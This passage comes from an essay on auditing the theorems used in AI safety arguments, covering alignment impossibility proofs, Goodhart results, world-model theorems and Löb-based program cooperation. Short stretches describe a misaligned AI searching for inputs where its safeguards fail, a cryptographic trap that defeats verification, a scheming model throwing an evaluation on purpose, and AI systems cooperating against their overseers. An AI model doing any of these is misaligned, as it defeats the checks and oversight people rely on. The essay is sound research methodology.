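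For longer inputs, sampling can provide a weaker guarantee. If a policy passes three billion random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a billion inputs of the same kind. These tests would take a lot of computation and would not catch a rarer trigger, but they would take less time than the age of the universe, which the preprint suggests verification might exceed.

A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case also leaves open how hard typical cases are. For example, a policy that ignores its input and always acts safely is trivial to verify. Chip designers routinely use software to solve logical formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, although the same software fails on some much smaller ones. Whether verifying trained networks is more like solving the easy formulas or the hard ones is an empirical question.

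Yao replies that a powerful misaligned AI would search for the situations in which its safeguards fail, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to demand safety on all inputs. But the theorem also assumes the worst case over policies, and an AI that searches for dangerous inputs is not necessarily hard to verify. The reply would be stronger if an AI could design its successor to defeat verification.

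The preprint describes such a design, a policy with a trap hidden behind a cryptographic key. The trap is active on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would find it more than 99.9% of the time. A trap active on one input in 2¹⁰⁰ would be a serious problem, but it would show only that some policies are practically impossible to check. Like its arguments, the preprint's conclusions vary. It calls alignment a "logical contradiction" at the start but later describes its results as "not a declaration of impossibility".

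### Narrower limits

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) state their conditions more clearly in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They study training that makes harmful outputs less likely without making any of them impossible, combined with a safety filter that can query the model only a limited number of times. Their first theorem is that if the original model could produce harmful outputs, the trained one still can. The theorem is correct, but the remaining probability might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

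The paper's main proposition is too strong. It states that for any limit on queries, there is a minimum rate of harm that every filter within that limit leaves. But the paper's definition allows a filter that refuses every prompt, which needs no queries and does no harm. The theorems in the appendix make the weaker claim that there are models, or kinds of harm, that limited filters cannot handle. One of them measures how far a filter falls short of an ideal that removes all harmful outputs and keeps the rest, so needless caution counts as failure, as it does in the containment proof.

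In the paper's experiments, the harmful share of one large model's answers to adversarial prompts fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The paper describes this as a plateau above zero, but the rate was still falling. Its summary is more cautious and close to what the paper proves. It claims only that filtering and reweighting cannot guarantee safety under the paper's conditions, not that alignment is impossible, and it acknowledges that the measured floors are not definitive.

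*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a broad conclusion from narrow theorems. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a developer picks the candidate model with the highest score, and the score is true quality plus an error. If no error is larger than 1 in either direction, the winner's quality is within 2 of the best available. If errors hugely inflate a few models' scores, the winner is probably one of those models, whatever its quality. The theorems the paper cites make this precise by comparing how often extreme errors and extreme quality occur. In the worst cases, further optimisation lowers true quality without limit.

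They acknowledge that these theorems hold for specific families of distributions and that nobody knows which family describes general-purpose AI. They still call the harmful case a "plausible default" and a limit on optimisation "necessary". The first claim is a reasonable judgement about risk, but ignorance of the distribution does not prove it. The second also depends on a view about how much risk is acceptable. One of their proposals is to stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, but this requires some estimate of the breaking point, which they say nobody can locate in advance.

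### Choosing which assumption to drop

An impossibility proof is most useful to system designers, because it lists demands that cannot all be met. Rice's theorem rules out a safety checker that takes any program, always answers and is never wrong. A checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid errors but will reject some safe programs. One that may be wrong can rely on tests. Armstrong and Mindermann used their theorem similarly, to show that an AI inferring human values from behaviour needs assumptions beyond simplicity.

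Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, drop the demand that a checker handle every program. They propose building AI from components and operations already proved safe. They also describe a filter that runs a judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with one approved beforehand. If the model and the judge always finish running, every output that leaves the filter passes the judge, however unpredictable the model is. Writing a judge that captures what people want remains unsolved.

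A network of fixed size always finishes, and if its inputs have a fixed length, one could in principle check them all. There are 2⁶²⁷² possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel, so the problem is decidable, but checking every input is infeasible. An agent that calls a model repeatedly until the model's output marks the task as done might never finish. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop.

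The paper goes too far in suggesting that alignment becomes decidable if a program is guaranteed to stop. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program, T, for n steps, and outputs something harmful only if T has stopped by then. It finishes on every input, but deciding whether it ever does harm requires deciding whether T ever stops, which is the halting problem. The designer therefore has to limit the length of inputs as well.

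## Write out and test the premises a theorem leaves open

Just as an impossibility proof leaves a designer to choose which demand to drop, theorems about what capable AI must be like leave work to whoever cites them. A written audit does that work in the open, in eight steps:

1. Quote the theorem exactly and name its source.
2. List its hypotheses.
3. Mark each hypothesis as met, approximately met, unmet or unknown for the system in question.
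4. Restate the conclusion without suggestive words.
5. Write down each bridge premise.
6. Try the same reasoning on a case with a known answer.
7. Name an observation that would count against the conclusion.
8. State the claim that survives.

The worked example is an argument about interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. The argument is that capable agents must contain a model of the world, so we can find it inside them. If this is right, researchers could check what an AI expects its actions to do before they let it act. The AI in this example is an agent built on a language model that maintains a company's software.

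### Quote the theorem

Two theorems from Google DeepMind support the argument. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that must keep making good decisions when someone interferes with its environment. Levine illustrates their method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose drug A cures only viral infections, drug B cures only bacterial ones, and an experimenter controls the share of patients with each. If the agent switches from B to A when the viral share reaches 40%, the drugs must look equally good to it there, so 0.4 times A's cure rate equals 0.6 times B's. The agent therefore acts as if A cures viral infections 1.5 times as often as B cures bacterial ones.

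The theorem concerns an agent whose regret, its shortfall from the best possible expected score, is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by fixing its value. For almost all environments that meet the theorem's assumptions, the agent's choices then determine an approximate map of the causes and effects that matter to its score. The map is exact when δ is zero, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

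*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue goals with several stages. The proof works by giving the agent either-or choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. An experimenter asks the agent to pick red or blue before it pulls the lever 100 times. Red wins if the door opens at most k times, and blue wins if it opens more often. An agent that maximises its chance of winning picks blue for every k up to 29 and red from 30 upwards, so the value of k at which its choice changes reveals the 30%.

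An agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.5 may pick the worse colour, but only if that colour has at least half the better one's chance of winning. This can move the switch by about two openings, so even this agent's choices reveal the probability to within about two percentage points.

The theorem covers any agent that achieves every goal of up to n stages with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Its policy "fully determines a model for the environment transition probabilities", with an error of at most

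√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. If P is 1/2 and the agent is optimal, the limit on the error is 0.1 for goals of 51 stages and 0.01 for goals of 5,001. Levine summarises the error as O(1/√n), meaning it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail. For small δ and large n, the paper gives a faster rate, δ/√n + 1/n.

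The main choice in this step is which version of the claim to quote. The paper's abstract states that the agent "must have learned a predictive model of its environment", and Levine's bibliography lists the paper under an earlier title, *General agents need world models*. The theorem proves only that the agent's policy determines a model, which is different from the agent needing a model or containing one. An audit that starts from an abstract or a title has therefore already assumed a bridge premise.

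### List the hypotheses and mark them

Some hypotheses are easy to miss because they stand outside the theorem. Richens and colleagues introduce two of theirs, that the agent sees the whole environment and never acts at random, in the text before their definition of an agent. For the software agent, the list looks like this:

| Hypothesis of the 2025 theorem | The software agent | Mark |
|---|---|---|
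| The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules. | Computers have finite memory, but colleagues and updates keep changing how the software responds. | Approximately met for short periods |
| Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. | The agent cannot restore data after it deletes the only copy. | Unmet |
| The agent observes the whole state. | It cannot see its colleagues' plans or most of the company's servers. | Unmet |
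| The agent never acts at random. | Language models usually pick words partly at random, but developers can turn this off. | Met if they do |
| The agent comes within a factor of 1 − δ of the best possible success on every goal of up to n stages. | Nobody knows the best possible success rate. | Unknown |

The marks depend on the system. For example, a robot that moves boxes around a closed warehouse would do better on most rows. The marks also depend on what counts as "approximately", and that judgement needs evidence.

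Richens and colleagues tested only the last row, the condition on success. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, giving some agents more experience than others. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The probabilities they recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal length at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at 4%. The condition on success can therefore be loosened in a small environment that the agent sees completely. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), covers partial observation, and listing its hypotheses in the same way would be the first step toward changing the mark for that row.

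The 2024 theorem fits the software agent less well. It assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, but a software agent is scored on the code it changes. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended, because this assumption mainly simplifies their proofs.

The theorem also assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's utility function. In the drug example, an agent that considers the two drugs equally effective, but values curing a viral infection 1.5 times as much, also switches at 40%. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the agent rates drug A more highly. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about Ann and her umbrella involves the same difficulty in reverse, because they wanted to learn the person's goal but did not know how the person plans.

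"Almost all" is another premise to write out and test. The theorem excludes environments with exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies without changing its average. An agent that cares only about the average never reveals what it knows about such a variable. These environments have zero volume in the space of possible parameter settings, but an auditor has to ask whether the real environment resembles a random draw from that space.

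This step usually fails when the auditor is too generous. They may mark a premise "approximately met" when its status is unknown, because the argument depends on it, or check the premises against a simpler system than the one in the conclusion.

### Restate the conclusion

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of model. In the 2025 theorem, it means only a list of numbers, one for each combination of a state, an action and a next state. In plain language, the theorem is that anyone who can find out how the agent would act for enough different goals can calculate roughly how likely each action is to lead to each state.

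The restatement leaves out "contain", "learned" and "inside". Replacing "contain" with "encode" would not have been enough, because "encode" suggests the same thing. An older theorem shows how little a suggestive word can mean. People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Both DeepMind papers point out that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

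"Accurate" also needs to be defined in concrete terms. Suppose a command has a one-in-1,000 chance of wiping a server. For an optimal agent and goals of 101 stages, the theorem permits an error of up to 0.0045, more than four times that probability, so the extracted model could give the accident a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited skill or short horizons need not learn rare transitions at all, and those transitions may matter most for safety.

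### Write down the bridge premises

Four premises lead from the restated conclusion to "we can find it inside them":

- Real agents come close enough to meeting the hypotheses.
- If an agent's choices determine these probabilities, some part of its network represents them.
- Researchers can locate that part and translate it into human terms.
- The agent uses that part when it decides what to do.

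Whoever lists the premises has to choose how finely to divide them. A useful check is whether each premise could be false while the others are true. For example, a network might represent the probabilities in a form nobody can read, or it might hold a readable version that has no effect on its behaviour. Writers are most likely to omit a premise when it seems too obvious to state.

On the second premise, Levine warns that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether or how the agent represents the model internally. For the 2025 theorem, Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities from the agent's policy, without looking at the network's internal activity, and they do not claim that the agent uses a model to plan.

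The last three premises have separate evidence. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which a small language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity, and when they altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that one network represented its world in a readable form and used that representation. But the experiment concerns the current state of a simple game, whereas the theorem is about what actions lead to.

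The premise about translation may be the hardest to support for a large model. In both theorems, the experimenter starts with a list of states or variables and recovers the model in those terms, but a trained network comes with no such list. Levine raises the possibility that an alien mind divides the world into concepts that ours cannot express, and describes early theorems on when two models' concepts must be translatable.

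A defender could question the agent instead of inspecting its network, as the experimenter did with the lever. That works even when a company keeps the network's parameters secret. But even the 20-state environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and a language model has far too many possible states to test. The method also relies on the agent trying to succeed at every test goal. A scheming model that recognised the test could pick the losing colour on purpose, and the theorem would no longer apply to it.

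### Try a case with a known answer

The test case should satisfy every premise the argument uses, and its answer should be known independently of the argument. The parody about overfitting tested counting arguments this way, by applying the same reasoning to a network that had in fact learned to add.

The world-model argument is often shortened to the claim that an agent that is good at what it does must have a model of its world. Suppose an agent pursues only immediate goals, such as having a door open one second from now, and can pull either of two levers that are equally likely to open it. Either choice is optimal whether that likelihood is 1% or 99%, so nobody can infer it from the agent's choices, even if they are always optimal. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this result, that nobody can extract even a rough model from the policy of an agent that is optimal only at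 immediate goals. This refutes the shorter argument but not the theorem, whose guarantee applies only when the agent's goals can have more than one stage.

An agent that is a giant lookup table is a good test of the premise that a network represents whatever its choices determine. Each row gives a history, a goal and the best action. Such a table can satisfy the theorem's hypotheses, so an experimenter could calculate the transition probabilities from its choices, even though no row contains them.

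A defender can fairly object that no real network is big enough to store such a table. The network therefore has to calculate its choices, and using a model may be the most compact way to do that. This is a plausible claim about inductive bias, and it belongs on the list of bridge premises. A test case can be unfair if it differs from the real system in a way that matters, but the person who says so should name the difference and support the claim that it matters.

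Checking a formula against a case with a known answer can also expose errors in the mathematics. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues recount an example in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025). An influential 2020 OpenAI paper gave an exact formula for the KL divergence, which here measures how much a model's outputs change if it writes n answers and someone keeps only the best. Other researchers built on the formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, but it turned out to be only an upper limit. Testing it on a model that always gives the same answer would have revealed this. Keeping the best of four identical answers changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0, but the formula gives 0.64.

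### Name an observation that would count against it

If researchers search a network for a world model and find nothing, anyone who claims the model can be found can always reply that the tools are not good enough yet. No failed search could then refute the claim. To make it testable, its proponents should say in advance which tools, which networks and how much effort it assumes.

A fair test could use small environments whose transition probabilities the experimenters know. One team would train agents, ask them either-or questions, and confirm that the probabilities can be inferred from their choices. Another team, without access to the answers, would look for the probabilities in the networks' internal activity. If this team usually failed, or if altering what it found didn't change the agents' plans, that would count against the argument.

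The experiment needs an untrained network as a control. Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe (a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity), it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the probe. If the same kind of probe does equally well on the untrained network, the probe has probably learned the environment itself.

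An observation can also count against one of the theorem's premises. If an agent handles long chains of goals well but the probabilities recovered from its choices are badly wrong, the agent or its environment must violate one of those premises. The µTransfer experiments similarly tested one infinite-width limit by checking its prediction on large networks.

### State the claim that survives

The argument about world models still shows that if an agent sees its whole environment, the environment's rules stay fixed, and the agent does nearly as well as possible on long chains of goals, then researchers can estimate from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each state. For an agent that maintains software, the theorems give researchers a reason to look for a model of its environment, but they don't guarantee that the agent has one or that researchers could read it.

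That is much weaker than the original argument, whose conclusion may still be true. The Othello experiment supports that conclusion directly, and similar experiments could establish it for larger models without relying on the theorems.

Whoever states the claim can choose whether to include such outside evidence, but it is safer to list it separately so that readers can see how much depends on the theorem. The usual mistake is to return to the stronger wording a few pages later. Richens and Everitt carefully list their theorem's limitations, but they also write that from a sufficiently capable and robust controller "we can always extract an interpretable causal model". Their experiments recovered models from simulated agents facing one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

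Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) are more consistent in *THINKSAFE*. They prove that if a safety filter removes some of a model's answers, training the model on the rest, in their original proportions, changes it as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. They add that this divergence alone does not determine how well the trained model performs, and they measure performance separately. Their method also prompts the model to refuse harmful requests, which alters those proportions, so they state the condition under which it still beats learning from a teacher model. In their smallest model, the method cut the average rate of harmful answers and needless refusals from 48% to 30%, and the average reasoning score fell by one percentage point.

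### What a proof checker adds

None of these steps checks the proof itself, but computers can increasingly do that. Willison (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. The company also published computer-checkable proofs in Lean. Willison noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. That number matters for judging the model's ability, but it doesn't affect whether a checked proof is valid.

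A theorem about cooperation between programs shows what checking premises can change. Under Löb's theorem, from 1955, if a system of arithmetic can prove "if statement P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adapted this to proofs of limited length and applied it to two programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other will cooperate. For large enough k, both find a proof and cooperate, even though the conditions seem circular. The result interests safety researchers because AI systems that can inspect one another might cooperate in the same way, including against the people who oversee them.

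A logic journal published Critch's theorem in 2019. In July 2026, Levine had one AI model write a set of open problems and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, check that they were well posed. While checking one, Sol found a gap in Critch's proof and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Anyone who had cited the theorem in those seven years had relied on a condition that the proof did not justify, and checking the bridge premises, however carefully, would not have revealed the problem.

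Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since proved a version in Lean for one specific proof system. A 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, had assumed that the effort of checking a proof within the system grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a weaker condition they could prove, that the effort grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. The computer checks those lines, but readers still have to check ten definitions, such as what counts as the length of a proof and what it means for a program to make a move.

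The project also overturned one of the 2022 paper's examples, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". The 2022 paper described this program as cooperating with an opponent that always cooperates, which fits the everyday meaning of "if". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove the "if" statement, which would make the program defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for large enough k, so the program defects against everyone. Restating the conclusion is meant to catch this kind of error, where a formal term is read in its everyday sense.

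Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is the one its author wanted. Levine describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Someone who needs an inequality for all positive numbers might get a proof for whole numbers only. In a more extreme case, a theorem about "every agent that meets these conditions" is true because the conditions contradict each other and no such agent exists. A proof checker would accept both theorems. Asking for one concrete example that meets all the hypotheses catches the contradiction, and comparing the formal statement with the plain restatement can catch the weaker theorem.

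As proofs become easier to produce, judging an argument depends more on reading the theorem's statement and testing whether it applies. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that their own result still needs this testing. The value of k at which cooperation begins is unknown, and they say much remains to be done to connect their small programs with large neural networks.

### Existing practices

Lipton and Steinhardt warned in 2018 about mathematics used for show, but their warning gives reviewers no procedure to follow, and such mistakes have continued. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a privacy paper that won an award at a leading conference in 2022. Critics showed that its theoretical results were meaningless because the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion.

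NeurIPS, another leading conference, requires authors to complete a checklist. For each theoretical result, they must say whether the paper gives all the assumptions and a complete proof. They can honestly answer yes even if the assumptions are false for the system the paper discusses. The checklist's advice on limitations is closer to the audit, because it encourages authors to consider how their assumptions might fail in practice. But authors do not have to mark each assumption for a named system, so a general sentence about idealised settings is enough.

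Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. They chose the name because a result can be correct and reproducible but described in a misleading way. Their example is "model collapse", the prediction that AI models will rapidly get worse as they train on text and images made by earlier models. The prediction followed from its assumptions, including that each new model trains only on the previous model's output. Other researchers found little or no decline when they mixed real data with the generated data.

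These cases show that critics can find bad bridge premises, but their corrections often reach few readers. One published critique of a well-known paper had 2% as many citations as the original. The correction of the ControlAI video appeared in comments under its script, where most viewers wouldn't see it. An official track for critiques might help, though Schaeffer and colleagues concede that peer-reviewed evidence about critiques is scarce and that they rely partly on anecdotes. They suggest a pilot to test it. The track would also need reviewers, who are already in short supply. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and reviewers have only a few weeks to read them, but finding a deep flaw can take much longer.

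Safety cases come closest to the full audit. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI system trained by debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a judge picks the winner. The sketch lists its theoretical and empirical premises separately. For example, the claim that good debaters are mostly honest depends partly on theorems about the debate game, but only experiments can show that training has produced a good debater and that the system stays honest after release.

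With this layout, a critic can attack one premise without rejecting the whole argument, and developers can see which experiments to run. It also takes a lot of work, because each empirical premise may need its own research programme, and the work has to be repeated when the system or its use changes. The layout is only a sketch, so nobody has yet used it to decide whether to release a model. A more modest trial would be to plant false bridge premises in a set of papers and see whether reviewers with a written audit find more of them than reviewers without one.
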